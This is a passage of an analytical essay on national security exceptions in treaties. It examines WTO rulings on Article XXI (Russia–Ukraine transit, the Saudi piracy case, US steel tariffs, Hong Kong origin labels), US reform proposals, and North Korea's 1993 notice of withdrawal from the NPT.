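Russia made the first step harder by refusing to name the emergency. At the second hearing, in May 2018, it asked a "hypothetical question" about whether there would be an emergency if a neighboring country suffered unrest close to the border and lost control of that border, refugees crossed it, and other states imposed sanctions without United Nations approval. When the panel asked how closely this resembled the real situation, Russia's representative said there was information that Russia could not disclose, and pointed to a paragraph in a report Ukraine had written for a routine WTO review of Ukraine's trade policy. That paragraph mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in the east.

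Ukraine objected that documents from such reviews should not be used in disputes. The panel allowed the reference because Russia was using it only to identify the situation it had in mind, not to prove a breach or to show that Ukraine had agreed that the situation was an emergency (7.118). It then relied on other evidence to decide whether there was an emergency. The UN General Assembly had passed a resolution on Ukraine's territorial integrity in March 2014, and by December 2016 it had recognized the situation as involving armed conflict. Many countries had also imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel found that an emergency had existed since 2014 and that Russia had adopted all the measures during it (7.126).

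Ukraine had put both resolutions before the panel, including the 2016 one condemning Russia's occupation of Crimea, but they ended up supporting Russia's defense. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) recounts that Ukraine asked the panel to state in its report that Russia had never relied on the resolutions, and the panel refused.

Russia had not spelled out its security interests either. But it had referred to the security of its border with Ukraine, and the panel considered the situation "very close to the 'hard core' of war or armed conflict" (7.136), where the interests at stake are fairly obvious. The panel described Russia's account as allusive but "minimally satisfactory" (7.137). It also noted that Russia had adopted the 2016 measures under a 2006 law authorizing economic sanctions in response to security threats. That evidence is rather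 weak, since a government can usually find a security law to cite, as the United States did for its limits on dairy imports in 1951.

The panel next asked whether the restrictions could plausibly protect those interests. Ukraine argued that the 2016 measures were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that they were direct or immediate responses to that agreement, but called this only part of the explanation (7.141). It saw Ukraine's turn toward the European Union, the collapse of Ukraine's relations with Russia and the foreign sanctions as one chain of events (7.142). The 2014 measures belonged to the same chain, because they stopped traders from evading the food bans Russia had imposed in response to the sanctions (7.143). All the measures also restricted traffic from Ukraine, whose border with Russia was insecure. The panel could not find them implausible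 as security measures, so it left Russia to decide whether they were necessary.

The panel therefore held that Russia had not broken the GATT and made no recommendation. Russia owed Ukraine nothing because the panel had found the measures lawful, rather than unlawful but excused. Ukraine had asked only for findings of breach, so the panel did not consider the redress for lawful measures that the American delegate had mentioned in 1947.

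### What remains for the state to judge

The necessity of the measure is the only element that the state judges entirely for itself. A panel will not ask whether a milder measure would have worked, as it normally would under the health exception in Article XX. Some governments had cited an arbitration over bananas in which the words "if that party considers" left room for review. The panel distinguished that case because the text there also required the state to follow stated principles, and Article XXI contains no similar requirement (7.147).

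A state is only partly free to define its essential security interests. The panel tied the phrase to a state's basic functions of protecting its territory and population from external threats and keeping order at home (7.130). Within that range, each government may decide which interests are essential, since threats and perceptions differ, but a panel can reject an interest that is stated vaguely or insincerely.

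The state has no special authority to decide whether a war or emergency existed, or whether it took its measure during one. The same applies to the other grounds, fissionable materials and military supplies, because the conclusion in paragraph 7.101 covers the whole list. Russia's case did not require the panel to apply those grounds, however, and it is harder to settle where supply of a "military establishment" ends than who should decide.

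Russia justified explaining so little by citing paragraph (a) of Article XXI, which lets a state withhold secrets. Ukraine objected that the paragraph could not relieve Russia of its duty to prove its defense. The panel did not settle this point because it thought it already had enough information.

This gap could matter a good deal, because a state that may keep silent under paragraph (a) and still win under paragraph (b) faces much less review than the five questions suggest. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen revive the lawyer Michael Hahn's 1991 suggestion that a state refusing all information could lose the exception's protection. That seems a fair compromise, since the state could keep its secrets but would bear the risk of doing so. It would also give some force to the members' 1982 decision on reporting security measures. According to Ukraine, Russia had reported none of these measures.

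### Is the plausibility test too weak?

Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, an economist and a lawyer, examined the trade data that the panel had not requested. Ukrainian exports to Kazakhstan fell from $2.1 billion in 2013 to $1.07 billion in 2014, $713 million in 2015 and $400 million in 2016. Exports to Kyrgyzstan fell by 24 percent in 2014, 26 percent in 2015 and 47 percent in 2016. In 2017 Ukraine's exports began to recover in its other main markets, including Russia, but not in Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan.

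These figures show how much trade was at stake, but they are poor evidence of Russia's motives, since a sincere measure can also be costly. The restrictions also cannot explain the whole decline, because Kazakhstan's purchases fell by about half in 2014 and the first transit bans began only that November. The failure to recover in 2017 is better evidence of the effect of the 2016 rules, though it too is weak evidence of why Russia adopted them.

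The choice of goods is much better evidence. Under the July 2016 ban, a product's customs duty rate decided whether it could cross Russia. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen give the example of railway passenger cars. Those with a top speed between 140 and 250 kilometers per hour carried a 10 percent duty and were banned, while faster ones were duty-free and could still pass. It is hard to think of a security interest that would justify treating them differently.

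Limiting the ban to dutiable goods has an obvious commercial explanation. In October 2015 the Russian prime minister had reportedly warned that European goods might enter the Russian market disguised as Ukrainian ones. Smugglers can gain by evading duties only on dutiable goods, so the criterion fits that fear well. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen offer a different but compatible explanation. Most of Ukraine's main exports to the two countries were dutiable, so the criterion allowed Russia to restrict most of the traffic. On either account the criterion served an economic purpose, though the ban may also have had other purposes.

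They make a similar argument about the detour through Belarus, asking why Russia would admit Ukrainian cargo at another border post if that cargo endangered it. The detour made the route from Kyiv to Kazakhstan's capital about 600 kilometers longer and added one or two days for trucks. Their argument here is less persuasive, because a government might well want to close a border beside a war zone and inspect cargo at a calmer crossing. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen themselves mention better security at the Belarusian posts as a possible reason.

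They also call the panel's reasoning circular. The panel used the same facts, above all the break between the two countries and the sanctions that followed, to find both that there was an emergency and that the measures were a plausible response to it. It hardly looked at how the measures worked. It noted that Russia had banned "certain classes of goods" but did not ask why Russia had chosen those classes.

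The main reply is that the text of Article XXI leaves necessity to the state, and a panel that weighed each measure's contribution to security against its harm to trade would be making that judgment itself. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen accept this in part, concluding that the ruling "failed economic scrutiny" yet stayed within the legal design of the clause. A second reply is that governments often act from mixed motives. Trade policy was part of the conflict over whether Ukraine would align itself with Russia or with Europe, and a state may try to protect itself by weakening an adversary's economy. The panel did not say whether weakening an adversary's economy for this purpose counts as protecting essential security interests.

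These replies justify the low standard better than they justify how the panel applied it. A panel can ask what a duty rate has to do with border security without deciding how much security Russia needs. Judge Keith wanted the International Court of Justice to ask France this sort of question in the Djibouti case. The panel could have asked Russia to explain the duty criterion and, if Russia gave no answer, rejected that ban while upholding the detour. Instead it assessed the measures largely together, so the hardest to defend benefited from the case for the easiest.

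Still, the test may be stricter in other circumstances. Russia could describe its interests in less detail because it relied on a nearby, widely known armed conflict, the kind of situation for which the drafters had written the exception. A government that relied on a milder crisis would have to describe its interests more fully, which would give a panel something definite to compare the measure against.

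### An emergency of the state's own making

In paragraph 7.121 the panel said it was irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency, so Russia could rely on a crisis that much of the world blamed on Russia. Under the general law of treaties, by contrast, a state cannot invoke a fundamental change of circumstances that its own breach caused. The contrast is awkward because the panel itself described war and emergency as a "fundamental change of circumstances" in paragraph 7.108.

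There are two replies to the objection that a state should not be able to invoke an emergency it caused. The first is that the text requires an emergency but does not require the state invoking it to be blameless. The second concerns the panel's competence. To apply a rule against self-made emergencies, three trade specialists would have had to decide who was to blame for the conflict in Ukraine, on a record in which both governments avoided discussing it. Such a ruling might have carried little authority and could have driven states away from the WTO's dispute system altogether.

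The rule also protects a state that is the victim of the emergency. In 2017 Russia brought its own complaint about Ukrainian bans on Russian food, railway equipment and other goods. Under paragraph 7.121, Ukraine could also rely on the emergency, without first proving that Russia had started it. Requiring proof of fault would have burdened both sides and slowed such cases.

A drawback of the panel's approach is that a state can itself create the emergency that releases it from its obligations. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), posted on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog the day the panel's report appeared, called "heightened tension or crisis" a low standard. In the author's view, any of several American military operations abroad would meet it, even if the United States had created the emergency. The author expected that a government would find it much harder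 to connect such an operation with tariffs on ordinary imports. If so, most of the protection against abuse lies in the plausibility test, which makes its lenient application in Russia's case more worrying. A treaty's drafters could prevent this kind of abuse by barring a state from relying on an emergency caused by its own breach of the treaty. Applying that rule would require a narrower inquiry than a general one into blame, and the treaty's own reviewers would be better placed to conduct it.

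### Two years and seven months

Ukraine filed its complaint on September 14, 2016, and the panel's report appeared on April 5, 2019. Consultations and setting up the panel took the first nine months. An accused state can delay a panel by one meeting, so WTO members put off Ukraine's request on February 20, 2017 and granted it a month later. The three panelists started work in June 2017 and took another 22 months, although the target in WTO rules is about six.

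The restrictions stayed in force during the case. Even if Ukraine had won, the ruling would have done little for exporters who had already lost their customers, because WTO law normally requires a losing state to change its measure but not to pay for past harm. A government acting in bad faith could therefore have used the exception for more than two and a half years before any ruling against it, and review that slow cannot prevent an unchecked exit from doing its damage in the first few months.

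Part of the delay came from the novelty of the case. The panel had to survey seventy years of practice and deal with a defendant that would not explain itself. Later panels could start from its answers. Even a slow ruling can influence governments that were not parties to the case, by showing them what they would have to prove. Ukraine also imposed trade restrictions of its own on Russia without waiting for the ruling, and its exporters turned to other markets. By Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen's figures, the European Union's share of Ukrainian exports rose from 26 percent in 2013 to 43 percent in 2018, while Russia's fell from 24 to 8 percent. Ukraine could adjust in these ways because the dispute concerned trade, where a harmed state can retaliate or find other buyers before a ruling.

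WTO members adopted the report on April 26, 2019, which made it binding on the two parties. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Calls WTO National Security Ruling 'Seriously Flawed'* (2019) reported that the American delegation also found the reasoning "unpersuasive". Russia had denied that the panel could review its claim but welcomed the result. Its economy minister called the decision precise and thought it would help Russia in its dispute with the United States over steel and aluminum, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *WTO confirms decision of arbitrators on transit dispute between Ukraine and Russia* (2019).

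Ukraine complained that the panel had made Russia's arguments for it, but did not appeal. Interfax-Ukraine reported that a working group under Ukraine's economy ministry had advised against an appeal because the panel's report contained findings that served Ukraine's trade interests and could help it in other disputes. An appeal would have risked the finding that a panel may review a security claim, and Ukraine evidently valued that finding more than another attempt to restore transit through Russia to Kazakhstan.

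## Steel tariffs, later rulings and the American refusal to accept review

Later panels followed the 2019 finding that a WTO panel may review a security claim. They ruled on a security exception in six more reports between 2020 and 2022. In all six, they decided for themselves whether an emergency existed and ruled against at least part of what the defending state had done. None of the six reports became binding.

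### A broken relationship and a pirate broadcaster

On June 5, 2017, Saudi Arabia cut its diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. The Qatari companies affected included beIN, a sports broadcaster with regional rights to many of the world's main football competitions. A pirate service called beoutQ soon began showing beIN's broadcasts in Saudi Arabia under its own logo. Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia was failing to protect intellectual property as a WTO agreement requires. Saudi Arabia relied on that agreement's security exception, which has the same emergency clause as the GATT.

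The panel in *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights*, which reported in June 2020, followed the 2019 test and readily found an emergency. According to the panel in a later WTO case, the Saudi panel treated the cutting of all ties as a sign of an exceptional and serious crisis. It counted the Saudi accusations as further evidence of how badly relations had deteriorated, without taking a position on whether they were true.

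The Saudi government had in effect prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, so the company could not sue in Saudi civil courts. The panel found that the security exception covered this measure, which could plausibly serve security because it fitted a general policy of ending contact between Saudis and Qataris. The exception did not cover the Saudi authorities' failure to prosecute beoutQ, because the panel saw no link to security. Prosecuting the pirates would not have required anyone in Saudi Arabia to deal with a Qatari, and the piracy also hurt rights holders from other countries.

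The Saudi panel applied the plausibility test better than the panel in Russia's case, which had assessed the restrictions largely together. The Saudi panel asked how each measure could serve the government's stated aim, and found that one measure could not, without questioning how much danger Qatar posed.

### Steel as a security interest

Section 232 of the American Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten to impair national security. It requires officials to consider the economic health of domestic industries as well as defense needs. In January 2018 the Commerce Department concluded that steel and aluminum imports were weakening the economy and endangering the supply of metal for defense and critical infrastructure. President Trump then imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum, and temporarily doubled the rate on Turkish steel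 to 50 percent. He exempted several countries, citing their security relationships with the United States, though some had to accept quotas instead.

The security argument had some basis, since a country that has closed its mills cannot quickly reopen them in a war. But Defense Secretary James Mattis, who agreed that unfair imports could harm national security, wrote in early 2018 that the military needed only about 3 percent of American steel and aluminum production. He also worried about how the tariffs would affect allies.

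China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey pursued their complaints to a ruling. The United States answered that Article XXI was entirely self-judging. It argued in USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021), written for the Norwegian case, that states had not given up their right to protect their security by joining the WTO, or agreed to let anyone review how they used that right.

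In China's case, the United States at first would not say which of the listed circumstances applied. After the first hearing, it said that its published information related most naturally to the emergency ground. At the second hearing, it identified the emergency as a worldwide excess of steelmaking capacity. It cited a G20 forum's report that the excess had reached about 737 million tonnes in 2016, the highest in the industry's history.

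The panels published their reports on December 9, 2022. In China's case the WTO panel held that an emergency in international relations must be at least comparable to war in the gravity of its effect on those relations (7.139). It drew support from the equally authoritative French and Spanish texts of the GATT, which refer to "grave" international tension. The American evidence showed that governments were worried about overcapacity but were working together to reduce it, and the panel did not consider this an emergency (7.147 to 7.148). The Commerce Department's findings did not support the American case either, because American law had never required the department to look for such an emergency.

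The WTO's panel report (2022) in China's case concluded that the tariffs exceeded the ceilings the United States had promised and that the exemptions discriminated among members. It recommended that the United States bring its measures into line with the GATT. Third World Network, a policy group based in Malaysia, reported that all four panels reached the same conclusion on the security exception. China complained in April 2018 and waited four years and eight months for its ruling, nearly twice as long as Ukraine.

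### The label on Hong Kong's goods

Another panel ruled against the United States on December 21, 2022, in a case about origin labels. After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020, President Trump determined that the territory was no longer autonomous enough to justify separate treatment. American customs officials then required goods made there to be marked "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, filed a complaint. Chaisse and Olaoye (2023), in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, cite Hong Kong's commerce secretary as saying that the affected trade was 0.1 percent of the territory's exports and that the purpose of the case was to defend its status as a separate customs territory.

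The WTO panel found that the rule put Hong Kong's goods at a disadvantage, because they alone could not be sold under the name of their place of origin. The United States replied that the erosion of democracy and human rights in Hong Kong threatened American security. It also argued that the GATT members' vote against Czechoslovakia in 1949 amounted to an agreement that Article XXI was self-judging. The panel answered that the vote had settled one complaint without interpreting the article (7.158).

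The panel defined an emergency as "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states or other participants in international relations (7.306). It placed relations on a scale from friendly to completely ruptured, and thought that most political tensions, even serious ones, would fall short of an emergency (7.310 to 7.311). Its definition was in one way broader than the 2019 definition, because it did not require an emergency to involve military interests or public order. The panel considered only how the events in Hong Kong affected international relations, and declined to judge the events themselves.

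By that measure, the American evidence was too weak. The United States had imposed sanctions on individuals and suspended several forms of cooperation, but it still treated Hong Kong's goods as Hong Kong goods when charging customs duties. No WTO member had cut diplomatic or economic ties. The panel found that the situation had not reached the "requisite gravity", as quoted in The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022). But the result was open to argument, since even the European Union, which rejected the claim that Article XXI was entirely self-judging, had told the panel that there were significant signs of an emergency.

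### When a state may act, but not how

These rulings made the emergency test stricter. *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, warns that a state that has to show a near-breakdown in relations may cut more ties than it otherwise would, then restore them a few years later. The cases lend some support to this concern, since Saudi Arabia had broken off all relations with Qatar and passed the test, while the United States had taken limited steps over Hong Kong and failed it. There is no sign yet that any government has escalated for this reason, but a clause that favors the harsher response gives states an incentive to do so.

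Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, object that panels have asked when a state may use the exception but not how. They argue that national security is a vague idea whose meaning depends on a country's resources and its tolerance for risk. The same measure can protect a country from attack or its producers from competition. Panels will sometimes approve protectionism or condemn real precautions unless they distinguish among the different aims that governments call security.

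In the steel cases, the panels found no emergency, so they never asked whether a tariff on steel from Norway, a military ally, helped American security. A government with a sincere and sensible plan to keep its mills open in peacetime would have lost for the same reason. In Russia's case, by contrast, the panel found an emergency and then approved a transit ban that depended on customs duty rates, even though those rates had no obvious connection with border security.

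A panel can review how a state acts without judging whether the action was necessary, which Article XXI leaves to the state. The Saudi panel asked only whether each measure had any intelligible connection with the stated aim. A panel could ask the same about tariffs, but under the present text it has no reason to once it has found that there is no emergency.

### Retaliation against the tariffs

In 2018, before the steel rulings, China and Turkey imposed extra duties on American goods. They argued that the steel tariffs were really import relief under the GATT's emergency tariff rule, which permits equivalent retaliation.

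The United States challenged the retaliation at the WTO and won. On August 16, 2023, a panel ruled against China's duties, the first American victory in the steel disputes, according to *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Another panel ruled against Turkey's duties that December. The right to retaliate does not apply to a measure that a government has "sought, taken or maintained" under a different GATT provision, and the panels held that the United States had imposed the steel tariffs under the security exception. The panel in China's complaint about the tariffs had reached the same conclusion in 2022, after examining the American statute, the presidential proclamations and the reasons for the exemptions.

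Panels therefore treated the same tariffs as security measures when deciding which rules governed them, but found them unjustified under the security exception. These findings are consistent, because a state can invoke an exception without meeting its conditions. Their combined effect is still troubling. By calling its tariffs a security measure, the United States deprived its trading partners of a lawful way to retaliate at once, and it also denied that anyone could review its security claim. The practical restraint on the United States was retaliation of doubtful legality.

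### Appeals into the void

A state that loses before a WTO panel may appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. WTO members fill the seats by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The United States blocked the reappointment of one Appellate Body member in 2016, under President Obama. It began blocking every appointment in 2017, under President Trump, and continued under President Biden. It complained that the body missed its deadlines, treated its own past rulings as binding precedent and otherwise exceeded its mandate. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 and now has no members.

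WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body can no longer hear appeals. A losing state can therefore keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. Saudi Arabia did this in July 2020. It later repaired its relations with Qatar, which dropped the case in 2022. The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023. Some WTO members, including the European Union and China, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined them.

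On the day of the steel rulings, USTR (2022) said that questions of national security "cannot be reviewed in WTO dispute settlement". It also said it did not intend to remove the tariffs, according to FX Empire's *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified*. It gave the same answer about Hong Kong's labels. In 2025 President Trump ended the country exemptions and raised the steel and aluminum tariffs to 50 percent for most suppliers.

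Alexander (2023), in *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling*, thinks the main effect of the steel rulings was to quash the idea of unlimited discretion under Article XXI. This is right as a matter of law, since every panel to consider the American reading has rejected it, but the rulings have had much less effect on American conduct. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022) doubted that Norway, Switzerland and Turkey would retaliate on the basis of the unadopted reports.

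The European Union, Canada and Mexico did better by bargaining. They had withdrawn their complaints after reaching agreements with the United States, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, a law firm's note. All three buy large amounts of American goods and had retaliated against the tariffs, which gave them leverage that Norway and Switzerland lacked.

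### Is it futile to review security claims?

The American case against review is partly practical. In a reform paper of March 2026, the United States called litigation over essential security "futile", because no ruling will change a government's view of what its security requires. A government that sincerely believes a measure is vital will keep it even if a panel of trade specialists rules against it. Defying such rulings may make it easier to ignore rulings on ordinary trade matters. Review also draws a trade body into political questions it is badly placed to answer. The Hong Kong panel, for instance, had to assess how close American relations with China were to breaking down.

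The United States also argues that self-judgment need not lead to abuse. It told the Hong Kong panel that in seventy years states could have invoked security in every dispute but had not. Kho and colleagues describe the reviewability of Article XXI as a key sticking point in the negotiations to restore the WTO's dispute system. Members that insist on reviewing a few security cases may therefore be giving up binding rulings in all other cases.

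So far, no government has withdrawn a security measure because a WTO panel rejected its use of the exception. This supports the claim that rulings do not change conduct, but it is partly because the United States helped disable the appeals system and then used that system's absence to keep the rulings from becoming binding.

The futility argument is strongest for sincere measures. A government that has relabelled an ordinary tariff as a security measure has no vital interest in keeping it, and might drop it if the security justification failed. According to Third World Network, China described the steel tariffs as this kind of measure, protectionism in the name of national security. If each state decides both what is necessary and whether an emergency exists, a panel could not reject even a tariff on cheese imposed on security grounds. Governments' past restraint in using the exception does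 not guarantee future restraint, because it depended on their fear that others would copy their excuses.

Governments' positions on review also tend to follow their interests. Russia had claimed complete discretion under the security exception in its dispute with Ukraine. By the time of the Hong Kong case, however, it was challenging the American steel tariffs, and it argued there that the American reading of the exception was contrary to the GATT's purpose.

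On balance, the American argument is a good reason not to order a state to withdraw a security measure. It is a weaker reason to forbid any finding on the measure, because a finding can give the injured states a lawful basis for responding and can serve as a warning to other governments about what they would have to prove. The argument also does not explain why the injured states should bear the losses caused by another state's security measure.

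### Paying for the exception

In December 2024, the Biden administration proposed combining full self-judgment with rebalancing. *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) reproduces the main part of the administration's paper. The proposal's legal basis was the non-violation claim, which offers redress for lawful but harmful measures and which the American delegate had described in 1947.

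Under the proposal, the injured state would agree not to challenge the use of the security exception. The state using the exception would agree not to contest the claim for lost benefits, provided the injured state had not already retaliated. An arbitrator would then calculate the loss, and the injured state could withdraw trade benefits of equal value.

Suppose Country A puts a 25 percent tariff on steel from Country B and cites its security. B's steel sales to A fall from $1 billion a year to $700 million. Nobody examines A's reason. The arbitrator sets B's loss at $300 million a year, and B raises its tariffs on A's whiskey and motorcycles until A's exports to B have fallen by about that amount. If A fears a war and values its steel mills more than the trade it loses, it will keep the tariff. If it only wanted to please its steelmakers, it may decide the tariff is no longer worth keeping.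 A's lost exports are the cost of using the clause, and they work like the penalty in Rosendorff and Milner's model.

The example also shows the scheme's limits. If the arbitration took a year, B would lose $300 million before it could respond, since retaliating earlier would release A from its side of the bargain. If B bought only $200 million of goods a year from A, it could not withdraw $300 million in trade. B's own consumers would pay more for whiskey and motorcycles, and its steelmakers would get nothing. The scheme also would not help the target of a total embargo, as Nicaragua found in 1986.

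Existing law does not provide for such a bargain. Kerstens and Reinsch, in CSIS's *Straight to Rebalancing*, identify three obstacles to using non-violation claims in security cases:

- The injured state must show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure when it negotiated the trade benefit. That is difficult when both Article XXI and section 232 had existed for decades.
- The rules call for a "mutually satisfactory adjustment" and do not mention retaliation. Simon Lester, a trade lawyer, reads this as a weaker remedy than the one for a breach, while the law professor Nicolas Lamp thinks that retaliation may still be available.
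- A panel must first find that the measure breaks no rule, which brings back the legal review that the United States wants to avoid.

No non-violation claim has succeeded since the WTO opened in 1995, though a few succeeded under the GATT. The 2024 guidelines would have removed most of these obstacles by having the parties agree in advance not to dispute the relevant points. *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* welcomes that, but asks how members would formalize the guidelines and whether the United States was ready for all the arbitrations its own security measures might lead to.

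Kerstens and Reinsch oppose the idea. They fear governments would conclude that "it is better to ask for forgiveness than permission", at a time when more and more economic policy is justified on security grounds. The danger is real for rich countries, which could afford to buy their way out of many promises. But at present a state can block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions, and owe nothing. Having to pay would restrain governments more than that, even if some could afford it.

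### The offer since 2025

The second Trump administration has kept the demand for self-judgment but has not repeated the offer of compensation. In its reform paper of December 2025, USTR asked members for a "shared understanding" that would prevent anyone from second-guessing a state's security decisions. According to a footnote, only the state can identify its security interests, decide how essential they are and choose measures to protect them. The footnote omits the circumstances listed in the exception, such as war or emergency.

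The March 2026 paper explicitly proposed an official interpretation under which each member would decide whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. A panel would only record that the member had invoked the exception. The Biden paper had almost the same wording but also included guidelines on rebalancing. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* asks whether those guidelines are still on offer, and the March paper does not settle the question.

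Many bilateral and regional trade agreements leave security to each government, as the United States points out, but their wording suggests that the GATT's exception is not completely self-judging. The security exception in the 2018 agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada covers measures a party "considers necessary" and has no list of circumstances. In its trade agreement with Peru, the United States added a footnote requiring a tribunal to find that the exception applies whenever a party invokes it. Negotiators could therefore write a completely self-judging exception when they wanted one, but the GATT's members kept its list of circumstances when they created the WTO.

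Changing the GATT's meaning by interpretation would also be hard. WTO rules require three quarters of the members, or 125 of the 166, to approve an interpretation, and in practice members decide by consensus. The rules also forbid using an interpretation to get around the procedure for amending the treaty. Opponents could reasonably argue that an interpretation that made the list unenforceable would amend the treaty.

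WTO trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from March 26 to 30, 2026, and spent a day discussing reform without a meaningful outcome, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). Talks resumed in Geneva in September. As of late September, Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe, who write the blog, knew of no reported movement on dispute settlement since December 2024. The 2019 reading of Article XXI therefore still stands, and the United States still refuses to be bound by it.

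## North Korea and Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993 to 2003

WTO panels could rule on security claims because trade law lets states bring complaints to them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no court or panel, so when North Korea invoked the treaty's supreme-interest clause in 1993 and again in 2003, only other governments could judge its reasons. They never settled whether North Korea had left the treaty.

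Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that governments have usually read the treaty as letting these countries separate plutonium and enrich uranium for peaceful uses. Such a country can therefore lawfully acquire much of what it needs for a bomb before it leaves the treaty.

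### The conditions for leaving

Article X(1) of the NPT has five elements:

- The withdrawing state makes the decision. It may leave "if it decides" that the conditions for leaving exist.
- Extraordinary events must have occurred, and they must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", which is the spread of nuclear weapons.
- Those events must have jeopardized "the supreme interests of its country".
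- The state must notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance.
- The notice must include a statement of the extraordinary events, as the state sees them.

Article X lets a state decide for itself whether extraordinary events justify withdrawal, but the state must give three months' notice and name those events. Anyone can check whether it has done so. The International Court of Justice enforced a similar duty to explain against France in the Djibouti case, but no court has automatic jurisdiction over disputes about the NPT.

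Bunn and Timerbaev, who negotiated the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, believe the drafters did not intend withdrawal to be purely self-judging. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), they recall that Egypt did not want withdrawal to depend on a state's "absolute discretionary power". Brazil asked why the Security Council should receive notice of withdrawal. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, the Soviet delegate replied that the treaty's effectiveness was bound to depend on the Council's powers. Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the Council and the other parties may judge whether a state's reasons are adequate.

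This history shows that the drafters wanted the Council to have time to react. It is weaker evidence that they gave anyone a veto over withdrawals, because Article X attaches no consequence to a poor reason. Britain and the United States had proposed a stronger check in their 1963 draft of the nuclear test ban treaty, whose withdrawal clause was the model for the NPT's. The draft would have let a state wishing to withdraw call a conference of all the parties to assess the situation. The negotiators dropped that idea, and nobody restored it in the NPT.

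The Security Council's power over a withdrawal comes from the UN Charter. *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Kirgis, 2003) pointed out that the Council could treat even a proper withdrawal as part of a threat to the peace and impose sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto such a decision.

### The notice of March 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying it with reactors. A new member must conclude a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but North Korea took six years. According to an account that the state news agency published after the withdrawal (KCNA 2003), North Korea maintained that it could not sign while the United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea and rehearsed for war there. The United States removed those weapons in 1991. In January 1992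 the United States and South Korea called off Team Spirit, their large joint exercise, and North Korea signed the safeguards agreement later that month.

Inspectors began work in May 1992 and found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had reported. As the IAEA observed at the time, such discrepancies are common and usually disappear on closer investigation, but some of these did not. The agency asked to sample two waste sites, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the IAEA's board backed a special inspection, a power that the agency had never used against an unwilling state. North Korea insisted that the sites were military and had no connection to nuclear work. It also objected that the request relied on American intelligence and that opening the sites would legitimize spying by a wartime enemy.

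On March 12, 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It objected to the resumption of Team Spirit, a joint US-South Korean military exercise that it called a rehearsal for nuclear war, and it accused the IAEA's inspectors of partiality. A memorandum North Korea sent to the IAEA confirms the date of the notice (DPRK Foreign Ministry 1994), though some later accounts give the year as 1994.

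On April 1 the United States, Russia and Britain, the depositaries that keep the treaty's official texts, issued a joint statement questioning whether North Korea's reasons for withdrawing were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. They recalled the assurances about nuclear weapons they had given North Korea as a member of the NPT. Their ambassadors circulated the statement at the disarmament conference in Geneva through *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General* (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993). The three governments urged North Korea to retract its notice, but they did not claim that inadequate reasons would make the withdrawal void.

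The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. On May 11 the Council adopted Resolution 825, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with its safeguards agreement, but did not order it to do either or threaten sanctions. Bunn and Rhinelander report that most members had been ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons, and that China's opposition produced the milder text.

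Direct talks between the United States and North Korea achieved more. In a joint statement on June 11, the United States gave assurances against the threat and use of force, including nuclear weapons. North Korea declared that it had decided unilaterally to suspend its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. One day of the three months remained. (Bunn and Timerbaev credit the former American president Jimmy Carter with this outcome, but he visited North Korea in June 1994, during a later crisis.)

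The notice period helped in 1993 by setting a deadline for talks, but it also gave North Korea leverage. The country obtained negotiations with the United States without admitting inspectors to the two waste sites, and it kept the option of reviving its withdrawal notice.

### Nine years of "unique status"

North Korea then claimed a "unique status" because its withdrawal from the NPT had neither taken effect nor been cancelled. In its 1994 memorandum, the DPRK Foreign Ministry argued that the safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended" since June 12, 1993, the day the withdrawal would have taken effect. North Korea let inspectors service their cameras and check their seals, but not investigate how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA's board and its general conference of member states rejected the claim and held that the agreement remained fully binding.

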